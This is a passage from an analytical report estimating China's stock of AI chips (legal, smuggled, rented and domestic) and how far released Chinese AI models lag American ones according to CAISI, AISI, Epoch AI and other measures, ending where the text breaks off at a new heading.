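| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

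Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from another press report about Huawei's own plans. The 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Just over a third of these Huawei chips depend on the stockpile and smuggled memory, so Huawei may not be able to repeat that output in 2027.

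### Smuggled chips

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk gives their 90 percent range as 17,500 to 780,000.

An earlier estimate of chip smuggling split two routes into factors, such as the number of sellers and the sales per seller, and used press reports to set a range for each factor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reuses some of these ranges, with 38 to 150 sellers each moving 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, for a total of 118,000 chips a year. The lowest values give a total of about 8,000, and the highest give 1.8 million. Most of that spread comes from the sales per seller, because reporters could count shops that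 offered banned chips, but only a few sellers told them how many they sold.

Grunewald and Fist also searched Chinese websites and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applied to every listing, those averages imply nearly 100,000 chips. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake.

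The paper says in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, and in another that a total of more than 100,000 is "more likely than not". The second phrase fits the paper's model better, because if the distribution is lognormal with the median and range above, the chance that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled is about 60 percent.

ChinaTalk counted the 140,000 chips for 2024 as 140,000 H100e and added 312,000 for 2025. Its simulation's median for 2025 had been 240,000 until a single case raised it by 30 percent. In that case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

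Epoch AI's median estimate is higher, at 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged diversions add up to about 282,000 H100e, half of it from the Supermicro case. Most of the rest concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seems to have imported about 50,000 more chips than its data centres hold. Epoch AI reduced the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raised it for undetected smuggling. It put the detection rate at 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the alleged chips reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and 2 million at 10 percent.

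A second calculation, based on sellers inside China, gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results of the two, which produced a narrower range than either had alone. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. Both methods rely heavily on the same few news investigations, and five cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the range should probably be wider.

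Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on indictments or interviews with smugglers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e. Differences in how the two countries record trade could explain some of it. But the figures would also miss any servers that smugglers label as tea or toys, as some have told reporters they do.

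### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries over the internet, which American rules generally allow. ChinaTalk simulated how many chips they use this way from reports of particular sites, such as a large cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the result to allow for unreported sites.

The total supply of rentable chips does little to narrow the estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, so ChinaTalk's central figure would be only 11 percent of that 9 million.

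Rented chips also differ from the rest because the US government could cut off access to them. They are easy to confuse with smuggled chips, so an analyst could count the same chips twice. Megaspeed's missing chips, for example, belong in the table as rented if Chinese customers are using them remotely in a Malaysian warehouse, but as smuggled if somebody has shipped them to Shenzhen.

### Combining the ranges

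The ends of ChinaTalk's range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, are close to the sums of the four estimates' low ends and high ends. Adding the ends this way makes sense only if the four estimates are all too low or all too high together. If their errors are independent, some will cancel. The usual shortcut is then to square the distance from each central estimate to the end of its range, add the squares and take the square root, which gives the distance from the central total to the end of its range.

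| Source | Distance to top of range | Share of upward uncertainty | Distance to bottom of range | Share of downward uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 110,000 | 1% | 65,000 | 1% |
| Chinese-made | 196,000 | 3% | 344,000 | 32% |
| Smuggled | 893,000 | 55% | 258,500 | 18% |
| Rented | 774,000 | 41% | 426,000 | 49% |
| Combined | 1,203,000 | | 609,000 | |

The resulting 90 percent range is about 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e. Smuggling is the main reason the total could be much higher than 2.8 million, and renting is the main reason it could be much lower. Better data on legal purchases would hardly change the range.

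The central estimate for chips physically in China is 1.8 million, with a range of 1.4 to 2.7 million. Smuggling accounts for 94 percent of the upward uncertainty in this estimate. Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate instead of ChinaTalk's raises the total, which also counts rented chips, to 3.1 million, with a range of 2.4 to 4.3 million.

These calculations assume that the original ranges are sound, although many of the inputs to those ranges are judgments. They also assume that the quantities being combined are independent, which is doubtful. Companies that rent more chips abroad may need fewer smuggled ones, which would narrow the combined range, while a surge in demand would increase both and widen it.

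### China's own figure

A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article put China's AI computing capacity at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, citing a March 2026 speech on the website of China's National Data Administration. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

An H100 can do about 1.98 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and 0.99 with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. China's total therefore equals about 800,000 H100s if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 million if 16-bit. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China is close to the 16-bit figure and more than twice the 8-bit one. It is unclear from the comment which format the speech used. A national total might also mix formats, since Huawei's 910C does not support the 8-bit format that analysts use to rate the H100.

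It is also unclear which chips the officials counted. They may have included old chips that no AI company would use for a new model, or left out smuggled ones. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so data centres might report them, but the Chinese government has little reason to publish a number that helps the United States find gaps in its export controls. Without knowing the format and the chip types, readers cannot tell from the official total whether the outside estimates are too high.

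### Chips with no known owner

Another approach is to start from world production and subtract every chip whose owner is known. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, does this with Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

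The "chips" in this calculation are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because China legally bought about 1.9 million Nvidia chips alone, more than the 1.12 million total. ChinaTalk estimates that China's legal purchases and Chinese-made chips come to 1.36 million H100-equivalents. Counting only Huawei's chips among the Chinese-made ones, as Epoch AI's ownership data does, lowers that to 1.16 million, which is close to 1.12 million. The 1.12 million therefore probably excludes smuggled chips, which the records would show as belonging to somebody else.

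Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million chips as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The figure is not evidence that such a cluster exists, because the chips could belong to thousands of universities, small companies and resellers. Some are probably smuggled chips that other analysts have already counted.

A million is also only a rough limit, because it is the difference between two large estimates. Some errors cancel. For example, an error in the count of Google's own chips affects both the production total and Google's holdings. Errors in dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers don't cancel, and a 5 percent error in the 20.2 million figure would equal about a million chips. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI looked only for large data centres, and the ones it has located house only 15 percent of the chips.

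A site with a million H100s would be very hard to hide, since it would draw about 1,000 megawatts. Satellites can usually identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100s covers only about 2,000 square metres, and other buildings that size rarely have large cooling towers. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that threshold.

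No one in that test was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined government might conceal a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Even 10,000 would be useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which 10,000 similar chips could supply in twelve days. The largest training runs now need far more.

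### Chips held and chips used for training

Most of China's chips are not training frontier models. ChinaTalk published a second article under the same title, in which Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China needs for the AI services it runs. He also arrived at 2.8 million H100e:

1. Serving users takes 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Installed chips are busy 55 percent of the time, so this requires 431,000.
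3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent of capacity, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, which requires about 128,000 chips.
4. Together that is about 560,000 chips. Corvino assumes that 20 percent of all China's chips are working at any moment, and dividing by 20 percent gives 2.8 million.

The match with the supply estimate is weaker evidence than it appears because the last step allows for idle time twice. If 20 percent of all chips are working at any moment, the total is the number of working chips divided by 0.2. With 237,000 chips working for users and an average of 34,000 working on training, that gives about 1.4 million. The 20 percent is also a guess, and Corvino's range of 10 to 30 percent gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million under his original method.

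His estimate that training uses 128,000 chips, less than 5 percent of the supposed total, is more informative. He started with the computing DeepSeek disclosed for its run, raised it by half because he suspects that Chinese companies understate their computing, and guessed how many such runs other developers make. The estimate could easily be several times too low for 2026, but even then training would use a minority of the chips.

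Many of the other chips are poorly suited to training. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of the 22 notable models built exclusively in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. This may change as Huawei's software improves, and Chinese developers already use domestic chips more than they used to.

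ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs either, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. A reader objected that delay shouldn't matter much for training and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are the bigger obstacle. The objection seems right, since most communication in a training run happens inside the data centre. If so, the cluster in Johor could matter more for frontier models than a larger number of Ascend chips in China.

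ChinaTalk's figures put about 670,000 H100e in China, excluding rented chips, Chinese-made chips and legal chips designed mainly for serving users. Two-thirds of the 670,000 are smuggled, so this figure, the most relevant to training, is proportionally less certain than the total for all chips. These chips also belong to many companies. If five large developers shared them equally, each would have about 134,000, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone can use about 1.7 million for training and serving its models.

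## How far China's released AI models lag

Chip counts give a rough idea of what Chinese developers could train. The models they have released are easier to assess because most of the leading ones are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them.

Analysts usually state the result as a lag, the time between the best American model reaching a level of performance and the best Chinese one reaching it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. If the lead is only a few months, an error of a few months in the estimate could reverse the conclusion.

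### Testing on American servers

The main official estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. To test a Chinese model, CAISI downloads its parameters and runs it on CAISI's own cloud servers, so the developer never sees the questions. CAISI uses the developer's recommended settings.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested a compressed version of the model that stores numbers less precisely, because Z.ai, a Beijing company, seems to serve that version to its users. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests to check that it had set the model up properly. It tested American models through their developers' online services, with the outer safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores.

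Some of the tests are exam questions. In others, the model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps to repair a program or break into a system. CAISI gives every model in a test the same basic tools and the same limit on how many tokens (short fragments of text) it can read and write.

### From scores to months

CAISI combines the results with a statistical model from educational testing called item response theory. Each AI model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

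p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each subject equal weight. It then reports abilities on a scale like chess ratings, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 ± 28 (95 percent confidence intervals). The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance. If V4 has a 10 percent chance, GPT-5.5 has a 61 percent chance.

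To turn the score into a lag, an analyst looks for the earlier American frontier model with the same ability and measures the time between the two releases. CAISI found that V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, so it reported a lag of about eight months.

CAISI gave no interval for that figure, but its scores allow a rough one. If V4 and GPT-5 both score 800 points, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, V4's margin of ±28 points equals about half a month of progress. If GPT-5's score has a similar margin, the difference between them has a margin of about ±40 points, or three-quarters of a month.

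The frontier may not have risen evenly. CAISI gave Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in early February, a score of 999. If that was the frontier at the time, progress was only about 33 points a month until February and much faster afterwards. Even at the slower rate, ±28 points is less than a month of progress either way, so a reader relying on the printed margins would put the lag between seven and nine months.

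### The choice of tests

DeepSeek's own results suggest a much shorter lag. On the tests in its technical report, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of tests therefore changes the estimated lag by six months, about twelve times the margin of error printed for V4.

CAISI's results show how this can happen without anyone reporting a false score:

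| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
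| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on the first three tests and by at most seven on the other six, where it is roughly level with Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's report included none of the first three. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, so it had to run V4 itself to get a score on that test.

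CAISI answers the charge of selective testing by pointing out that it committed to the set of tests before seeing the results, and that it included two it considers uncontaminated, PortBench and the unpublished part of ARC-AGI-2. Fixing the tests in advance stops an evaluator from dropping those with unwelcome results, but the choice of tests still affects the measured lag. CAISI could have committed in advance to a set of nine tests with five about hacking, or to a set with none. Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking it.

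Another objection is that CAISI has an interest in the answer. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on AI chips, and a long lag can be taken as a sign that the controls work. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that CAISI's first published DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI had tested an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, but that Commerce Department leaders left the results unpublished for months. These are reasons to look for independent tests, though they do not show that any score is wrong.

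CAISI could have shown the effect of its choices by leaving out one subject at a time and publishing the lag each time. If the lag had stayed between seven and nine months, readers could have trusted the estimate more. If it had fallen to three months without the abstract puzzles, they would have known that the estimate depended heavily on those puzzles.

### From eight months to six

In July 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June, was similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6. The lag was therefore about six months overall and four months in hacking. This time CAISI named the matching models instead of stating the lag in months. It also drew a 95 percent band around the trend of the American frontier but did not convert the band into a range of months.

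Some of the two months that China appears to have gained since the spring probably comes from a change of tests. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests, and added ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI lists scores for both Chinese models on eight tests. GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead of V4 on the hacking puzzles and within about two points on the rest, including PortBench, where it was slightly behind. Such similar results hardly support matching V4 to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which came out four months later. CAISI could have removed the doubt by retesting V4 on the July tests and publishing its new lag beside the old one.

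CAISI also learns very little from the mathematics tests now. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent on one of the three, while Anthropic's far more capable Mythos Preview scored 95.0. Dropping ARC-AGI-2 left four equally weighted subjects instead of five, which raised the weight of mathematics from a fifth to a quarter.

The next Chinese model to attract attention was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. They tested only hacking:

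| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not given as one figure |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The two institutes did not estimate a lag. They based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone and rightly gave it a wider interval than other models' scores for that reason. But an interval calculated from one test cannot show how the model would have done on others. ExploitBench results also vary with the set-up. Earlier in July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 ± 0.9 percent on the same test, and the new figure of 24 percent is well outside that margin.

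News reports often described Kimi K3 by its rank. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the model ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its rank fell because American companies had released several new models, and each one that scored higher pushed it down a place, however small the difference.

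A percentage gap can also mislead readers who don't know how hard the tests were. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored within two percentage points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test but only about half as high on ExploitBench.

### Other measures of the lag

Epoch AI combines results from many public tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, but in 2026 the best open-weight models have been Chinese and the best closed ones American. In May, Epoch reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

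The estimated lag depends on when an open model counts as having caught up with a closed one. Epoch refits its index many times on random resamples of the test scores, and counts the open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the refits. An open model that is probably worse can therefore count as caught up. If Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

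Epoch also measures the lag from a later date than CAISI does. CAISI counts from the release of the matching model, while Epoch counts from the last date on which the best closed model was no better than the open one. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly above GPT-5 and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 was then eight months old and Gemini 3 Pro five. From the same scores, an analyst could therefore put Kimi K2.6 eight months behind using CAISI's method or five months behind using Epoch's.

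A third calculation converts the gap in points into months. Epoch AI put the gap at 8 points on average, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months, and the interval is six to a little over nine months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, measures only hacking ability, using two kinds of test. On a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a set of long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore gave the lag as 4 to 7 months. The two ends of that range are separate results for short and long tasks, not a margin of error. AISI trusts the short-task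 result more because there are many more short tasks.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own tasks and matched it to the same American model that CAISI had matched it to for hacking. This is some evidence against the suspicion that CAISI's results reflect its department's interests.

A blogger, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4. The estimates for this one model are:

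| Basis of comparison | American model that GLM-5.2 matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking, CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All subjects, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks, AISI | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

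Z.ai's claim spread first. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model could match Opus 4.8 as an agent. In CAISI's tests on PortBench, a benchmark Z.ai could not have trained for, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

The same thing happened with the next version, GLM-5.3, in August. Z.ai reported that the model beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it six to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking.

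It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the hacking lag had narrowed from the 6–10 months it had been for most of 2025. Epoch's average for all subjects rose from three months over 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. Both findings could be right if Chinese developers have concentrated on hacking and coding. Epoch's one-month rise is also small compared with how much its estimate changes depending on the definitions it uses.

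These figures give the age of the American model that a Chinese model has just matched, and do not predict when a Chinese model will match today's best American one. AISI warns that the lag it measured does not indicate whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. The figures also depend on release dates, and developers in both countries may have better unreleased models.

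### Errors in both directions

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling answers instead of reasoning. Developers can also train a model heavily on problems that resemble a popular test. Both make a model look better than it is, and public tests are the most vulnerable to both.

Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models*, compared how far open models lag behind closed ones on 9 public and 8 private tests. They recorded when a closed model first passed each score on a test, such as 50 or 55 percent, and how many months later an open model passed it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such cases, they estimated a current lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on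 private ones. They found the lag had grown since R1.

Contamination fits the difference well but may not explain all of it. All three reasoning tests are private, and open models may actually be weaker at reasoning. American models can also have an unfair advantage on private tests. OpenAI had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and companies that test their models on ARC-AGI through an online service expose its questions. Both kinds of exposure would make the lag look longer than it is.

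Chinese models can also score too low because of how evaluators run them:

- **Hosting.** To keep private questions away from Chinese companies, many evaluators use other firms' copies of the models, which sometimes have subtle faults. CAISI avoids this by running its own copy and checking it against the developer's scores.
- **Prompts.** CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10 percent lower without it. Near the top of the scale, that is a large loss. A fall from 98 to 90 percent cuts the odds of success from 49 to 9, which is worth about 290 points on CAISI's scale if the tasks are equally hard.
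- **Tuning.** AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.
- **Token limits.** A model that needs more text to reach the same answer may run out before it finishes. Whether that is unfair depends on the question. A limit is reasonable for comparing models at equal effort, but a determined attacker might simply pay for more.

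American models' scores also depend on how the test is set up. A reader of Ihle's article pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were about six points below the official ones, partly because CAISI averages the results differently. An error that affects Chinese and American scores equally has little effect on the estimated lag. But comparing CAISI's score for a Chinese model with the official score for an American one would overstate the lag.

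### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. Developers commonly and legitimately use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but American companies forbid rivals from distilling theirs. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, The Korea Times reports. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that "much of the PRC’s apparent progress" rests on such extraction.

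The word "apparent" is only partly fair. A model that learned to write working attacks through distillation can still write them, and where it learned makes no difference to a defender. Distillation makes a test misleading only if the distilled model does well on common tasks and fails on unusual ones. That would be another reason to prefer private tests, and could explain some of the difference that Ihle and colleagues found.

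Distillation matters more for judging what Chinese developers could build without American models to learn from. A six-month lag does not show that, just as a count of Huawei's chips did not show how many it could make without Taiwanese dies. The more Chinese progress depends on distillation, the more American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking it.

The public evidence does not settle how much of the progress comes from distillation, and "much" could mean a fifth of it or most of it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests and would offer less to copy. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, the opposite of what we would expect if this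 explanation were right. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's results: the company is very good at its work and has been building this line of models since 2021.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Ahmed gives no probability for that maximum, and the present lag could be anywhere from three months to ten. If the lag grows, analysts will also have to work out whether the crackdown, a shortage of chips or faster American progress caused it. They could start by running V4, GLM-5.2 and their successors on the same private tests.

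## Unreleased Chinese models and Beijing's aims

The tests that put Chinese models a few months behind covered only released models. They did not cover models that a company or ministry keeps private, what China's armed forces have built on top of released models, or any new training method whose results will appear only in the next generation.

Carlos Perez, a security analyst, told The Cipher Brief that because China has such private models, the true gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". Private Chinese models can only make the gap smaller. It could be larger if American companies are holding back even better models, or if public scores overstate the Chinese models' abilities.

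If both countries eventually release their best internal models, the lag between those models is the measured lag, plus the time American developers wait before release, minus the time Chinese developers wait. Suppose the measured lag is six months. If the Americans wait three months and the Chinese wait one, the internal lag is eight months. If the Americans wait one month and the Chinese wait five, the internal lag is two months.

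### Would Beijing hide its best model?

In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, four writers put odds on what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. The company might release it as usual, the state might give ministries and trusted companies access first, or the state might keep the full model secret and allow only a weakened public version.

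| Writer | Usual release | Staged release | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Aqib was impressed that Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3 without any visible intervention. Jordan thought President Xi Jinping had learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot produce such breakthroughs itself. Irene pointed to China's record of secret strategic projects, including its early nuclear weapons and industrial cities hidden in the west of the country. Reuters had reported that month that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models.

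Kent's board might have settled on "a serious possibility" here. The table shows that the writers put the chance of a secret model between 10 and 45 percent, and it shows who disagrees. The average, about 23 percent, would have hidden that disagreement. Irene's forecast will be hard to score because she admits that outsiders would not find out if she was right.

### What could give a secret model away

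A secret project would still need people, chips and electricity. The table rates how much each kind of evidence could reveal.

| Evidence | Unreleased models | Military adaptations | Research methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff movements | Moderate: few people can lead such work | Weak: a small team can adapt a released model | Moderate: people take methods with them |
| Chip purchases | Weak: they limit what a developer could train | Very weak | None |
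| Power use | Weak: it shows that a site is busy | None | None |
| Publications | Weak, except for a sudden silence | Moderate for existence, weak for quality | Strong while companies keep publishing |
| Human sources | Strong if reliable | Strong if reliable | Strong if the source understands the work |

Staff movements are probably the best clue outsiders have to a secret model. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk expects that the state would have to absorb part of an existing company to build one, because China has so few leading researchers. Outsiders would notice if thirty of the best-known researchers stopped publishing and travelling. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb, and told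 Stalin. But AI researchers also stop publishing when they join a company that doesn't publish, so their silence is weaker evidence of a secret project than the physicists' silence was.

Chips and power are weaker evidence, because neither shows whether a data centre is training a secret model or answering customers' questions.

More efficient methods can make chip counts misleading. If a developer halves the computing that training needs, its 10,000 chips can do the work of 20,000, and nobody could tell this from counting chips. Chinese companies have so far published much of their research on such methods. Chan cites a DeepSeek design that processes long texts with less computing and that Z.ai later adopted. But some Chinese developers have begun to keep their models closed, and they may start to keep their methods secret too.

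Evidence on military use comes mostly from documents. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged in June 2025 that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work, and that the PLA and the defence industry had "very likely" adapted both foreign and Chinese language models. Since the PLA can use foreign models, Chinese developers' lag does not limit the models available to it. Documents rarely show how well the adapted models work.

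A person inside a company or ministry could reveal a model's test scores or a decision to withhold the model. The agencies' experience with Penkovsky and Curveball shows that the value of such reports depends heavily on judging the source correctly.

### The official threat assessments

In the US intelligence agencies' annual assessment of worldwide threats, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2025) wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It also wrote that the PLA "probably" planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support network attacks. It attached no confidence level to either judgment and gave no range for anything about Chinese AI.

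China's State Council had announced the 2030 goal in a 2017 plan, so the agencies were using one of their strongest probability terms for something that was hardly in doubt. They did not say how likely China was to reach the goal, which is what a reader would want to know.

In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) dropped the "almost certainly". It called China "the most capable competitor" and wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". The AI section gives no likelihood term, confidence level or range for China. It also doesn't estimate China's lag, its number of chips or the chance that it has an unreleased model. Neither this assessment nor the earlier one defines an AI "leader" or the "most influential" AI power, so people could still disagree in 2030 about whether China has become one.

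The agencies could have been as careful about Chinese AI as they were elsewhere in the same document. They wrote that al-Qaeda "probably has between 15,000 and 28,000 members". They also wrote that Iran could develop a long-range missile by 2035 "should Tehran decide to do so", which distinguishes Iran's ability to develop the missile from its decision to develop one.

Members of the public and most of the people arguing about AI policy see only the agencies' public summaries. One defence of the summaries is that the agencies offer policymakers more in a classified setting, and the classified estimates may well contain ranges. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that the agencies had given AI far more prominence than in the two previous years. The agencies described China's AI goals without any hedging, although an article in The National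 Interest (2026) complained that they had hedged on the most pressing threats, such as a crisis over Taiwan.

The Pentagon's December 2025 report was no more precise. DefenseScoop (2025) quotes its judgment that Chinese progress on language models in 2024 "has narrowed the performance gap". This gives the direction of change but not the size of the gap, and it describes the situation a year before the report.

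The private company Recorded Future (2025) came closer to a usable estimate when it wrote in May that Chinese models "likely" lagged by about three to six months, based on public ratings. On the American scale, "likely" leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that the lag was outside that range, although the sentence does not indicate whether it would be shorter or longer.

### A proposal for watching Chinese AI

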